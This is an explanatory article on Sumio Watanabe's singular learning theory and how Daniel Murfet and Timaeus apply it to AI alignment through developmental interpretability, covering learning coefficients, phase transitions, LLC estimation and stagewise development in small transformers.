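# Daniel Murfet and the use of Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory in AI alignment

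## Watanabe's theory of singular models

Singular learning theory (SLT) is a mathematical theory of Bayesian learning. It covers statistical models, such as neural networks, in which different parameter settings can give the same probability distribution. Sumio Watanabe, now professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo, developed the theory over more than two decades with his students and collaborators. The standard sources are his books *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009) and *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics* (2018).

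Daniel Murfet is an algebraic geometer who worked for years at the University of Melbourne. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, says in its profile *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he left academia in early 2025 to direct research at Timaeus, an AI safety non-profit. He argues that Watanabe's theory can be the basis for a science of how neural networks develop during training, and that AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, needs such a science. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, he credits Watanabe with nearly everything he explains about the theory.

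### Regular and singular models

A parameter, written w, is the list of all a model's adjustable numbers. For a neural network, these are its weights and biases. Each parameter defines a probability distribution over possible data. For a network that predicts a number, the usual choice is a bell curve centered on the network's output. The true distribution is the unknown process that generates the data. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all parameters, called the posterior, instead of picking one parameter, and updates it as samples come in.

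Most textbook statistics assumes that the model is regular. This means that different parameters give different distributions, and that the distribution changes at a nonzero rate when the parameter moves in any direction. Formally, the second condition is that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the distribution changes in each direction, is positive definite. A model that fails either condition is singular.

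Neural networks fail both conditions, as a single ReLU neuron shows. The neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a bias, and replaces a negative result with zero. The result is then multiplied by an outgoing weight and passed to the next layer. Doubling the incoming weights and the bias doubles the neuron's value, and halving the outgoing weight cancels the change, so the next layer receives the same input as before. Two different parameters therefore give the same function, which breaks the first condition. The same argument works with any positive factor in place of 2, so there is a continuous path of parameters along which the function stays the same, which breaks the second.

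Degeneracy is the name for such ways of varying a parameter without changing what the model computes. In the interview Murfet calls the rescaling kind boring. Every ReLU network has it, and if it were the only kind, one could remove it by fixing a scale for each neuron and carry on as before. The theory is about degeneracy that varies across parameter space. If a neuron's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights and bias can take any values, and if the incoming weights and bias are zero, the outgoing weight can take any value. Where all of them are zero, one can change either the outgoing weight or the incoming weights and bias, but not both together. With just one incoming and one outgoing weight, the equivalent parameters form two crossing lines, and the crossing point is a singularity in the geometric sense.

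Many classical methods fail for singular models because they rely on the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior near its peak with a Gaussian. The loss measures how badly a parameter fits the data, and its curvature in each direction determines the Gaussian's width. In a degenerate direction the curvature is zero, so the Gaussian would have to be infinitely wide, and the formula includes the logarithm of a determinant that equals zero, which is undefined.

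The Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for choosing between models, gives a model with d parameters a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n after n samples. If this penalty applied to neural networks, it would rule out almost every large one. Statisticians derive it from the Laplace approximation, and Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) point out in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* that the derivation does not apply to neural networks. Watanabe's corrected penalty is λ log n, where λ can be far smaller than d/2.

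### The learning coefficient

This λ is the learning coefficient, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold (RLCT). It depends on the population loss, which is averaged over the true distribution rather than over one finite dataset. For a simple example, suppose that near its minimum the population loss looks like x₁² + … + x₁₀², plus a constant. All ten variables affect the loss, and λ = 10/2 = 5. If only eight of the ten variables appear in the sum, the other two can vary freely, so the minimum is a two-dimensional plane instead of a point, and λ = 8/2 = 4. A lower λ means a more degenerate solution, with fewer effective parameters.

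Halving the number of squares works only in this special case. In general λ comes from a volume. Pick a small tolerance ε and measure the volume V(ε) of all the parameters whose loss lies within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks the volume shrinks too, and λ is the exponent:

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

Sometimes a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side. For ten squares, the near-optimal parameters fill a ten-dimensional ball of radius √ε, whose volume is proportional to ε⁵. For eight squares, the volume is proportional to ε⁴. Halving the tolerance therefore divides the volume by 32 in the first case and by 16 in the second. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) describe λ as roughly the number of extra bits it takes to halve an already small error.

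They also give an example where counting squares doesn't give λ. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero along two crossing lines, and near the crossing, the volume of the region with loss below ε scales as ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. For w₁² + w₂², λ = 1. At a tolerance of one ten-thousandth, and ignoring constants, the near-optimal region takes up about a tenth of the space for the degenerate loss and a ten-thousandth for the other. In networks, too, λ can be far below half the parameter count. Murfet and colleagues estimated λ at about 0.56 for one ReLU network with 21 parameters. Half the parameter count is 10.5, and counting squares would have given 8.

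Algebraic geometry gives a way to compute λ exactly. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on the resolution of singularities guarantees a change of variables that locally turns the loss minus its minimum into a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d). The same change multiplies the volume element by a product u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d). Then λ is the smallest of the ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). For the sum of ten squares, setting x₁ = u and writing each of the other nine variables as u times a new variable turns the sum into u² times a factor that never vanishes, and multiplies the volume element by u⁹. This gives λ = (9 + 1)/2 = 5, as before.

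Nobody knows how to carry out the change of variables for realistic networks. Researchers have exact values of the learning coefficient for a few families, such as networks without nonlinearities. As recently as 2026, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* derived bounds for networks of only three layers.

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the learning coefficient computed in a small ball around one parameter. Researchers can use it to compare two solutions within the same network. The idea is implicit in Watanabe's work, and Lau and colleagues, including Murfet, defined it explicitly and gave a method for estimating it.

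People who use the theory call a solution with a low LLC "simple", which can mislead because it means simple for this particular model to implement. Lau and colleagues build a one-parameter model, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, in which f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table has λ = 1/16 and the identity has λ = 1/2, so the lookup table counts as simpler. Their intuition is that real networks are unlikely to behave this way, because their weights act more like source code than like a tuning dial.

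### Free energy and generalisation

Watanabe's two main results connect λ to learning. Take a region of parameter space around some solution. Its posterior weight, before normalisation, is the integral over the region of the prior probability times exp(−nLₙ(w)), where Lₙ(w) is the average loss of parameter w on the n samples seen so far. The free energy F of the region is minus the logarithm of that weight, so the region with the lowest free energy holds the most posterior probability. For large n,

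F ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the loss on the sample at the best parameter in the region, λ is the learning coefficient there, and log is the natural logarithm. The first term penalises inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

The second term arises, roughly, because the factor exp(−nLₙ(w)) makes the contribution of any parameter negligible if its loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/n. This leaves the volume of parameters whose loss is within about 1/n of the minimum, which is proportional to (1/n)^λ by the definition of λ. The negative logarithm of (1/n)^λ is λ log n. In a regular model λ = d/2, so this term equals the earlier penalty, (d/2) log n.

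The second result is about prediction. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of all the parameters, weighted by the posterior. Its expected loss on new data, G, satisfies

G ≈ L₀ + λ/n

where L₀ is the lowest population loss that any parameter achieves. This follows from the first result in one step, which Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, sets out: the expected loss on the next sample equals the rise in expected free energy from n samples to n + 1. The rise is L₀ + λ(log(n + 1) − log n), and the difference of logarithms is close to 1/n. With λ = 5 and a thousand samples, the predictor sits about 0.005 above the best achievable loss, however many parameters the model has.

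Both results have conditions that matter for deep learning. The λ/n formula holds for the averaged predictor. The error of a single best-fitting parameter also falls like 1/n, but in singular models its constant is generally larger than λ. Practitioners train a single parameter by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) still considers it an open question whether the theory predicts what gradient descent selects.

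The theorems also require the loss to be an analytic function of the parameters. The loss of a ReLU network may not be, though Murfet and colleagues found nearly identical estimates with a smooth substitute for ReLU. The formulas hold if some parameter reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is a harder condition to meet. If none does and the model is singular, Watanabe warns that the free energy can behave differently. No network reproduces the distribution of human text exactly, so it is unclear how far the formulas hold for real data.

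### A crossover between two solutions

The free energy formula has a consequence that the rest of Murfet's programme leans on: the region with the most posterior probability can change as data accumulate. Suppose a network has two separate solutions. One is simple, with λ = 4. The other is more complex, with λ = 5, and its loss is lower by 0.01. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, treat the general case by subtracting one free energy from the other. Here the simple solution pays an extra 0.01n for its inaccuracy and saves log n on complexity, so it has the lower free energy as long as

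0.01n < log n

This holds up to about n = 647. After that the accurate solution has the lower free energy, and its lead grows quickly.

| Samples n | Accuracy cost of the simple solution, 0.01n | Complexity saving, log n | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 4.61 | 37 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 400 | 4.00 | 5.99 | 7 to 1 for the simple solution |
| 647 | 6.47 | 6.47 | even |
| 1,000 | 10.00 | 6.91 | 22 to 1 for the accurate solution |
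| 2,000 | 20.00 | 7.60 | about 240,000 to 1 for the accurate solution |

In SLT, a phase transition is a shift of the posterior from one region of parameters to a qualitatively different one. In the large-sample theory of a regular model with a single best parameter, the posterior just narrows around that parameter, so no comparable shift occurs.

The transition also comes later than is best for prediction. If each region is treated as a separate model, the second formula gives the simple solution an expected loss of 0.01 + 4/n above the minimum and the accurate solution 5/n. These are equal at n = 100, so between 100 and 647 samples most of the posterior is on the solution that predicts worse. Watanabe notes that, in general, the model with the lowest free energy need not have the lowest generalisation loss.

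The figure of 647 assumes that the terms omitted from the formula cancel between the two solutions, which they may not. These terms grow more slowly than log n and include a constant that depends on the shape of each region and on the prior. If they favour the accurate solution by 2 units of free energy, the crossover drops to about 400 samples, and if they favour the simple one by 2, it rises to about 880. The simple solution leads by at most 3.6 units, at n = 100, so an omitted difference of 4 in favour of the accurate solution would remove the simple phase. The formula also uses losses on the sample drawn, so the crossover varies between datasets. Murfet says in the AXRP interview that because nobody knows the lower-order terms, the theory alone cannot guarantee that phase transitions occur in real systems, or even in toy ones.

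## How Murfet took up the theory and taught it

Murfet was a pure mathematician for most of his career. He wrote his doctorate at the Australian National University under Amnon Neeman, then worked on derived categories, an abstract part of algebraic geometry, and on mathematics connected with string theory. His University of Melbourne staff page, *Dr Daniel MURFET*, lists his interests as mathematical logic, algebraic geometry and topological field theories, but not statistics.

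### From linear logic to Watanabe's book

Murfet came to machine learning through logic. Linear logic is a formal system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. Proofs in such systems correspond to computer programs, and Murfet worked on a version with derivatives, which measure how a program's result changes when the program changes very slightly. Neural networks learn by following derivatives, so it was natural to ask whether a program, or a proof, could be learned from data in the same way. Murfet's homepage (Murfet 2016, updated later) lists a 2016 talk with Huiyi Hu on linear logic and deep learning, several talks on derivatives of Turing machines, and a November 2019 colloquium on the mathematics of AlphaGo.

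AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Murfet was struck that its neural network played strong Go even without searching through future moves. He took this as a sign that much of what people call reasoning consists of perceiving a problem in the right way, and that deep learning might therefore go further than his colleagues thought.

The match also unsettled him. He tells AXRP that he did mathematics to put his "little brick in the wall", perhaps decades before someone else would have. That was a much weaker reason to spend a life on it if machines would soon do the same work in seconds for a few cents of electricity. The more he believed they would, the harder he found it to continue his old research.

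The other influence was a preprint by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They had found that, across quite different tasks, a model's error falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as the training data grow. The preprint dates from 2017, though Murfet remembers it as new when he read it in September 2019. The regularity suggested to him a general law that a mathematician could study, as physicists had studied heat once there were steam engines.

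Watanabe's 2009 book offered a way to do that, but when Murfet first opened it he thought "that can't possibly be true, this is some kind of crazy theory", and put it away. On AXRP he places this after he had read Hestness, but elsewhere he has placed it several years earlier. In each account, he returned to the book once he was taking deep learning seriously. He now ranks it with Alexander Grothendieck's foundational treatise on algebraic geometry among the books that have most influenced his mathematics. Almost nobody outside Japan worked on the subject, and the exception he names is Shaowei Lin, who had written a doctoral thesis on it in the United States.

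### The 2020 paper

In October 2020 Murfet and colleagues posted *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, which they describe as an invitation to the theory. Susan Wei, then his colleague at Melbourne, is the first author of the 2023 journal version. Most of the paper's theorems are Watanabe's. The authors explain them to deep learning researchers and add two sets of small experiments.

One set of experiments tests whether the learning coefficient λ rises as the true distribution becomes more complicated, as one would expect from Watanabe's theory. The network has two inputs, five hidden neurons and 21 parameters. The target networks have the same shape, with three, four or five of the hidden neurons active.

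To estimate λ, the authors sampled parameters from the posterior at several temperatures. A higher temperature weakens the influence of the data, so the samples stray further from the best parameters and their total loss rises. Watanabe had proved that, for large datasets, the total loss rises roughly linearly with temperature, with slope λ. A low λ therefore means one can disturb the solution a good deal before it gets much worse. SiLU is a smooth substitute for ReLU. The estimates below used 1,000 data points per target, and their standard deviations are in brackets.

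| Active neurons in the target | λ with ReLU | λ with SiLU |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.526 (0.027) | 0.522 (0.026) |
| 4 | 0.540 (0.025) | 0.539 (0.021) |
| 5 | 0.555 (0.002) | 0.556 (0.021) |

All of these are far below the regular value of 10.5, but the evidence for the upward trend is much weaker. Each step is between 0.013 and 0.017, smaller than all but one of the standard deviations in the table. The order is the expected one for both kinds of neuron, which is some evidence for the trend, but three targets in one tiny network don't establish a general rule. There was also no exact value of λ for this network to check the estimates against. The paper proposed that small networks with known coefficients should become standard benchmarks for such methods.

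The other set compares Bayesian averaging with using a single best parameter, which should generally predict worse in a singular model. Full averaging is infeasible for most networks, so the authors trained a network by gradient descent, froze its early layers, and averaged only over plausible settings of the last one or two layers. They then measured the error on new data for several sample sizes n and fitted a line of the form slope/n, where a lower slope means a better predictor.

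| Network | Single best parameter | Averaging over the last layer | Averaging over the last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 early hidden layer, no ReLU near the end | 10.71 | 6.41 | 9.71 |
| 1 early hidden layer, ReLU near the end | 5.34 | 3.15 | 3.12 |
| 5 early hidden layers, no ReLU near the end | 1.44 | 1.30 | 1.29 |
| 5 early hidden layers, ReLU near the end | 1.98 | 1.47 | 0.84 |

Averaging helped in all four cases, by 9% to 58%. The authors had expected averaging over two layers to beat averaging over one, since it is closer to the full Bayesian predictor, and were surprised that it often didn't. They suggest that the sampler may work less well on the more singular problem.

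They also tried the Laplace approximation, which uses a Gaussian and breaks down for singular models. It failed completely over the last two layers, as the theory predicts. But over the last layer alone, where they expected it to be sound, the slopes were between about 1,100 and 2,200, hundreds of times worse than the slope for the single best parameter. Singularity therefore probably does not fully explain the poor results.

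The paper ends with open problems that Murfet's group kept returning to: whether stochastic gradient descent behaves like sampling from the posterior, how to estimate λ in a large network, and what happens when no parameter reproduces the true distribution. In 2023 the group published an estimator for the local learning coefficient, which was an answer to the second problem.

### The metauni seminar

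Three months after posting the preprint, Murfet helped to start metauni, a community of scholars who meet and teach in Roblox, an online platform best known for children's games. Participants walk around a three-dimensional world as avatars, talk by voice, and organise themselves on the chat service Discord. The community dates its founding to 11 January 2021 and its first public event to eleven days later. Murfet comes first in its chronological list of people who built the software.

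Much of the early work went into giving mathematicians somewhere to write. James Clift added working whiteboards in February 2021 and, in May, a way to replay them. Later versions kept the boards after a session ended, and visitors could open them in a web browser. Anyone could join, and the organisers offered to help newcomers set up their own seminars.

Murfet ran the seminar on singular learning theory, which met weekly for an hour and a half and had the motto "Singularities are knowledge". *Learn about SLT*, a reading list from Timaeus, refers newcomers to dozens of its sessions. The seminar was still running in May 2025, when it was the only event on metauni's schedule for the week.

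The recordings are numbered and published under the title *singular learning theory*, starting with "What is learning?". Other sessions cover the mathematics of Watanabe's proofs: Fisher information, bounds on the partition function (the integral whose negative logarithm is the free energy), the first of his main theorems, and the geometry of small networks. From about the twentieth session, the topics are closer to current AI. One session reviews scaling laws as of late 2022, and another covers in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt.

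In the twenty-fourth, Murfet's student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts presented his master's thesis. He also ran a reading group on AI safety at metauni in the hour before the SLT seminar. Murfet says that Farrugia-Roberts probably cared more about alignment than anyone else around him, and that he discussed it with Farrugia-Roberts more than with anyone else. Two other regular organisers, Rohan Hitchcock and Will Troiani, later gave research talks on problems connected with SLT. Hitchcock had taught statistical mechanics at metauni, and Troiani had co-run a seminar there on the foundations of mathematics.

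Several of Murfet's students wrote the papers that made the theory usable in experiments. Timaeus lists Edmund Lau as first author on one of the earliest, about estimating the learning coefficient, and Zhongtian Chen as first author on another, about phase transitions in a toy network. Both were doctoral students at Melbourne.

The LessWrong page *Singular Learning Theory* draws on the metauni seminar and collects introductory posts, including Jesse Hoogland's *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Carroll, another of Murfet's co-authors, wrote plain-language companions to the group's papers. These posts probably reached far more alignment researchers than Watanabe's books, which require a good deal of algebraic geometry and probability theory.

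### From "no" to a research programme

Murfet did not take up the theory for AI safety. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, wrote to ask him what it could contribute to alignment. Murfet recalls on AXRP that he answered, "no, I don't think it is useful for alignment". The alignment research that made immediate sense to him as a mathematician, such as Vanessa Kosoy's and Scott Garrabrant's, seemed far from statistical learning theory. Also, no one knew whether Watanabe's results about Bayesian learning applied to networks trained by gradient descent.

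Murfet had already read the warnings about uncontrollable machines that Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote in the mid-twentieth century. He thought the danger was serious but not urgent, "because AI didn't work". Later he came to believe that AI would work, but he didn't connect this with the danger. A 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen on the implications of scaling disturbed him, and so did GPT-3's in-context learning. Until then he hadn't been able to see how an AI system could develop its own goals and pursue them dangerously. He says that Gietelink Oldenziel's questions forced him to connect the danger with his belief that AI would work.

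Murfet took the problem seriously but was not hopeful. In an interview with Gietelink Oldenziel some time before the June 2023 summit, he said that alignment might not be possible at all. He found the case for danger simple and robust, since competent agents that compete for resources will leave some of their number badly off. The proposed solutions seemed to him to need several lucky breaks in a row. When asked whether deep mathematics could help, he said that this wasn't yet obvious to him.

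By the middle of 2023 Murfet had sketched how the theory might help with alignment. The phase transitions it describes could play a role in the study of neural networks similar to that of growth stages in developmental biology. The plan became known as developmental interpretability. Murfet says it was quite speculative at the time, and that it was reasonable to doubt whether the mathematics was more than an attractive distraction. He changed his mind before most of the experiments he now cites in support of the programme were done. He did so because he believed that AI progress reflects something universal and because he had read the alignment literature more closely.

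Murfet says that the preliminary ideas were his and that Gietelink Oldenziel, Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and several of his students developed them into the agenda. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, a November 2024 interview with Filan, Hoogland calls Murfet "the one who really put forth this agenda of applying SLT to alignment". In a later joint interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, Hoogland says that developmental interpretability was one of the first applications "we came up with". He treats developmental interpretability as one part of a wider agenda, and his "we" may well include Murfet, who was sitting beside him, so the accounts need not conflict. They are consistent if Murfet supplied the direction and the first outline and the group worked out the programme.

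### The Berkeley summit and Timaeus

The new group first presented itself to a wider public in June 2023, at a two-week meeting in Berkeley. Shaowei Lin, who had been one of the few people outside Japan to work on the theory, announced the program in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023). The first week would consist of introductory lectures, streamed live from the Topos Institute, and the second of research talks. The lectures would cover the theory, the statistical physics behind it, and a research agenda for applying it to alignment. Lin wrote that understanding the knowledge and computation inside an AI system, and how they form, would not solve alignment on its own, but that significant progress would probably need a breakthrough in that understanding.

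Watanabe gave a keynote of about half an hour. He had developed the theory for problems in Bayesian statistics, but his audience wanted to use it to make AI safe. He seems to have had little direct part in that work. He is not among the founders of Timaeus, and in interviews Murfet treats him as the source of the theory rather than as a partner in applying it to alignment.

Four months later, *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) introduced a non-profit to pursue the programme and credited Murfet with establishing the research agenda. Timaeus began with a $142,000 grant and worked mostly online. The Cognitive Revolution introduces Murfet as a founder alongside Hoogland, though Murfet didn't sign the announcement and kept his university post. Another version of the announcement from Timaeus gives his title as research director and mentions plans for a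 course at Melbourne in late 2024, "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety", modelled on the methods courses physics students take.

Hoogland told Filan in late 2024 that Murfet and his students concentrated on the theory, while Timaeus ran the experiments and tried to bring the tools to frontier models as quickly as possible. In early 2025, Murfet gave up his tenured position to work for Timaeus full-time.

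### After the university

By then other people were teaching the subject too. In one week of May 2025, Pepin Lehalleur (2025) lectured at King's College London (*Singular learning theory and machine learning*), and Furman (2025) gave an online introduction for the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm (*Introduction to singular learning theory*). Both have written papers with Murfet.

Murfet turned to recruiting mathematicians. With Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson, he organised the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, a programme that ran from 3 November to 12 December 2025. The organisers thought that many mathematicians wanted to contribute to AI safety but had no clear way in, and they hoped the programme would produce a list of guiding questions. The talks covered much more than singular learning theory. Marcus Hutter spoke on his mathematical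 model of a perfectly rational agent, and Chris Olah of Anthropic spoke on reverse-engineering neural networks. Kosoy, whose work Murfet had once found clear but remote from his own, gave a series of talks.

Some of the talks returned to the open problems of 2020. Hitchcock spoke about the samplers that researchers use to estimate the learning coefficient in very large networks. Experiments suggest that the samplers work, but he described the theory behind them as poorly understood and in several respects surprising. He also tried to restate more precisely the question of whether training is a form of Bayesian learning, which was still open five years after the preprint.

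In 2026 most of Timaeus's leaders, including Murfet, joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, to found a larger non-profit. They launched it as Sequent and soon renamed it Resolution. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years and to raise an initial $100–150 million. It plans to pursue several theoretical approaches, including singular learning theory, and to use AI heavily to automate the research. Geoffrey Irving, until then the institute's chief scientist, leads the research, and the directors of the research areas report to him.

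Several of the people who built Murfet's programme joined it as his students. The new organisation's founders, however, do not currently plan to take on people who still need substantial mentorship, and they acknowledge that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers.

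## The claim that networks develop in stages the theory can detect

Developmental biologists try to understand an animal's body by following its growth from the embryo and working out the key steps. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023), which Murfet co-wrote with three others, proposed studying neural networks in the same way.

The usual approach, mechanistic interpretability, tries to reverse-engineer a finished network. Developmental interpretability would study training one phase transition at a time and use that history to understand the final network. The analogy with biological development helps only if different networks develop alike, much as the organs of all mice fit together in the same way even though every mouse is unique.

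Its central conjecture is that most of the sudden changes researchers see during training are phase transitions in SLT's sense. For the programme to work as planned, four things need to be true:

- The Bayesian posterior of a neural network jumps between different kinds of solution as data accumulate.
- Training by SGD resembles that process closely enough for the theory to predict something about it.
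- Researchers can estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) in large networks, since this is the number that should change at a transition.
- The network's internal structure forms when the LLC changes.

### Jumps in the posterior

The clearest evidence for the jumps comes from a network with 18 parameters. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) studied a network that compresses six inputs, only one of which is nonzero at a time, into two numbers and is trained to reconstruct all six from them. The main weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, one per input, and in many solutions the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. A pentagon represents five of the inputs, and a hexagon represents all six.

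| Solution | LLC | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 7 | 0.0687 |
| Pentagon with a positive bias for the ignored input | 8.5 | 0.0618 |
| Hexagon | 8.5 | 0.0482 |

For the plain pentagon and the hexagon, the LLC is half the number of directions that affect the loss. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, so 17 of the 18 directions count near the hexagon, giving an LLC of 8.5. Near the pentagon, the sixth arrow and its bias can also vary freely, which removes three more directions and gives 14/2 = 7.

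The theory therefore predicts that the posterior will concentrate on the simpler pentagon when data are scarce and on the more accurate hexagon when there are more data. The free energy formula puts the change at about 600 samples. To check this, Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior at a range of dataset sizes, using ten datasets for each size, and counted the polygons. The posterior moved from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 samples.

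This is a good result for the theory, but the formula becomes exact only as the number of samples grows without limit, and no theorem establishes that 600 is enough. Chen and colleagues advise against reading much into the match below about 400 samples. Murfet tells AXRP that the constant term, usually neglected in the theory, isn't small in this experiment.

*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, a critical post, argues that in high-dimensional networks the formula's error at finite data could grow exponentially with something like the number of parameters. An experiment with 18 parameters can't rule out such errors in much larger networks.

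### From the posterior to gradient descent

SGD moves one setting of the network's weights through the loss landscape, whereas the posterior is spread over all possible settings. The 2023 proposal acknowledges that this is awkward. A training run is much like a single particle, and physicists don't speak of phase transitions in a single particle. The reason to expect a connection between SGD and the posterior is that the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both.

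In the toy model, training with SGD partly matches the theory's account of the posterior. Chen and colleagues started 400 training runs from points drawn from the posterior for 100 data samples. The loss repeatedly levelled off at values that match the known solutions, and solutions with lower loss had higher estimated LLCs. SGD therefore moved from simple, inaccurate solutions to complex, accurate ones, as the theory predicts the posterior should.

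However, the jump from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest one in the posterior, never appeared in training. The longest listed sequence of SGD transitions ends at the pentagon with a positive bias. That solution has the same LLC as the hexagon and a higher loss, so the two main terms of the free energy formula never give it a lower free energy than the hexagon. In this model, the theory seems to describe the intermediate stages of training better than its endpoint.

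Chen and colleagues propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, whenever training moves from one solution to another, the posterior has a transition between the same two solutions. The reverse need not hold, because SGD can get stuck where a high barrier or a long distance separates two solutions. Their analysis supports the hypothesis for all but two of the transitions they saw, and was inconclusive for those two.

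Murfet says on AXRP that applying results about the posterior to SGD is not rigorously justified, and he doesn't expect that to change soon. He thinks the comparison between the two is most plausible when training could settle on either of two similar solutions, one simpler and one more accurate. When the solutions are far apart in parameter space, he thinks the outcome depends too much on the whole path of training.

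Murfet also points to deep linear networks, which have many layers but no nonlinearities. When their weights start out small, they tend to learn a crude approximation first and add complexity one step at a time. This is the order SLT describes, but he calls it a big leap to assume that networks in general do the same.

In a review of the proposal, Vanessa Kosoy identifies this gap and one other. Exact Bayesian inference is computationally intractable, so Kosoy suggests extending the theory to an algorithm that a computer could run. The other gap is the lack of an explanation for what makes neural networks special among singular models.

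Murfet responds to the worry about SGD by arguing that the LLC makes sense without the posterior. It measures how perturbing the weights changes the loss, which is a property of the network regardless of how it was trained. If the LLC keeps changing when new structure appears, he expects the missing proof to seem "a little bit academic".

I think this is a fair defence of the LLC as a measuring instrument, but it gives up a lot, because without the link to the posterior the free energy formula no longer predicts which solution training will reach.

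### Estimating the LLC

To estimate the LLC of a trained network, Lau and colleagues perturb its weights and see how much worse it gets:

1. Record the loss at the trained parameter, w*.
2. Change the weights many times in small steps. Each step combines a move downhill on a small batch of data, a pull back towards w*, and random noise.
3. Average the loss over the parameters visited, and subtract the loss at w*.
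4. Multiply the difference by nβ. Here n is the number of samples and β is an inverse temperature: a higher β means the loss restrains the noise more strongly.

The sampling method in step 2 is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). If the loss near w* is a sum of squares, the noise raises the loss by about 1/(2nβ) for each square, ignoring the pull towards w*. Directions in which the loss is flat add nothing. With ten squares and nβ = 30, the loss rises by 10/60, and multiplying by 30 gives 5, the correct value.

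The pull towards w* keeps the sampler from moving to other solutions. This matters because a region's learning coefficient is the lowest value at any point in it, so enlarging the region can only lower the coefficient or leave it unchanged, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes.

Murfet was at first very pessimistic about sampling the posterior of a large network, and he still doubts that anyone will ever do it accurately. He hopes that the local learning coefficient (LLC) depends only on fairly robust features of the posterior, and that a sampler using little compute can detect them.

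Miki Aoyagi had worked out the exact learning coefficients of deep linear networks, so estimates could be checked against them. Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, did this for networks of up to 100 million parameters and found close agreement. Lau and colleagues report that the estimates stay accurate when SGD has to find the minimum first, as it does in practice.

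This shows that the method can work at scale, but deep linear networks are an easy case. *From Global to Local* (2025), a benchmark study of samplers, explains that their learning coefficient is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions, while in other models that is only an upper bound. In the earlier example of w₁²w₂⁴, only one direction leads away from a typical solution, so the bound is 1/2, but the true value at the crossing is 1/4. Real networks may have much more of this kind of degeneracy, and the test is little evidence of whether the estimator can handle it.

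Even in the toy model, the estimator gave negative values for some of the most degenerate solutions unless the researchers tuned it further, and a learning coefficient can't be negative. The estimates still put the solutions in the right order.

Another problem is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum of the loss, and a network in the middle of training usually isn't at one. Researchers apply the formula anyway and rely on a strong enough pull towards w* to keep the estimates stable.

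Murfet told AXRP in 2024 that "we have basically no idea" whether the values are right for language models. He thinks they are most likely wrong, but he puts more trust in how they change over training. *Timaeus in 2024* reports that the group has since scaled its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. This shows that researchers can run the method on large models, but not that the numbers it gives are correct.

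### Stages in a small language model

If changes in the LLC can be trusted, the next step is to check whether anything happens inside the network when they occur. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, using two small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Murfet had the original idea for the method and coordinated the project, while Jesse Hoogland and George Wang led the experiments.

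The larger transformer had about three million parameters and learned to predict the next token, a word or piece of one, in text from the Pile, a large public collection of writing. It had two layers of eight attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. The researchers estimated the LLC throughout training and marked a stage boundary wherever the curve levelled off. They then looked for changes in what the network did and how it did it.

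| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The network learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It starts to use position and learns common short phrases |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and in-context learning appears |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the researchers could find |

Previous-token heads and induction heads form a circuit that continues repeated text. If "Prior Art" has appeared once and "Prior" appears again, the previous-token heads supply the information that "Art" followed "Prior", and the induction heads use it to make "Art" more likely.

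The smaller transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to solve regression problems from examples in its prompt. It also went through five stages. In the first 1,000 steps it learned to ignore the examples, and between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use them. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, the LLC fell sharply, the network got worse at handling unusually large inputs, and many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero. The researchers found nothing significant in the last stage either.

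Eight of the ten stages coincide with an understandable change. Training runs from other random starting points gave similar stage boundaries. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature didn't show these boundaries clearly.

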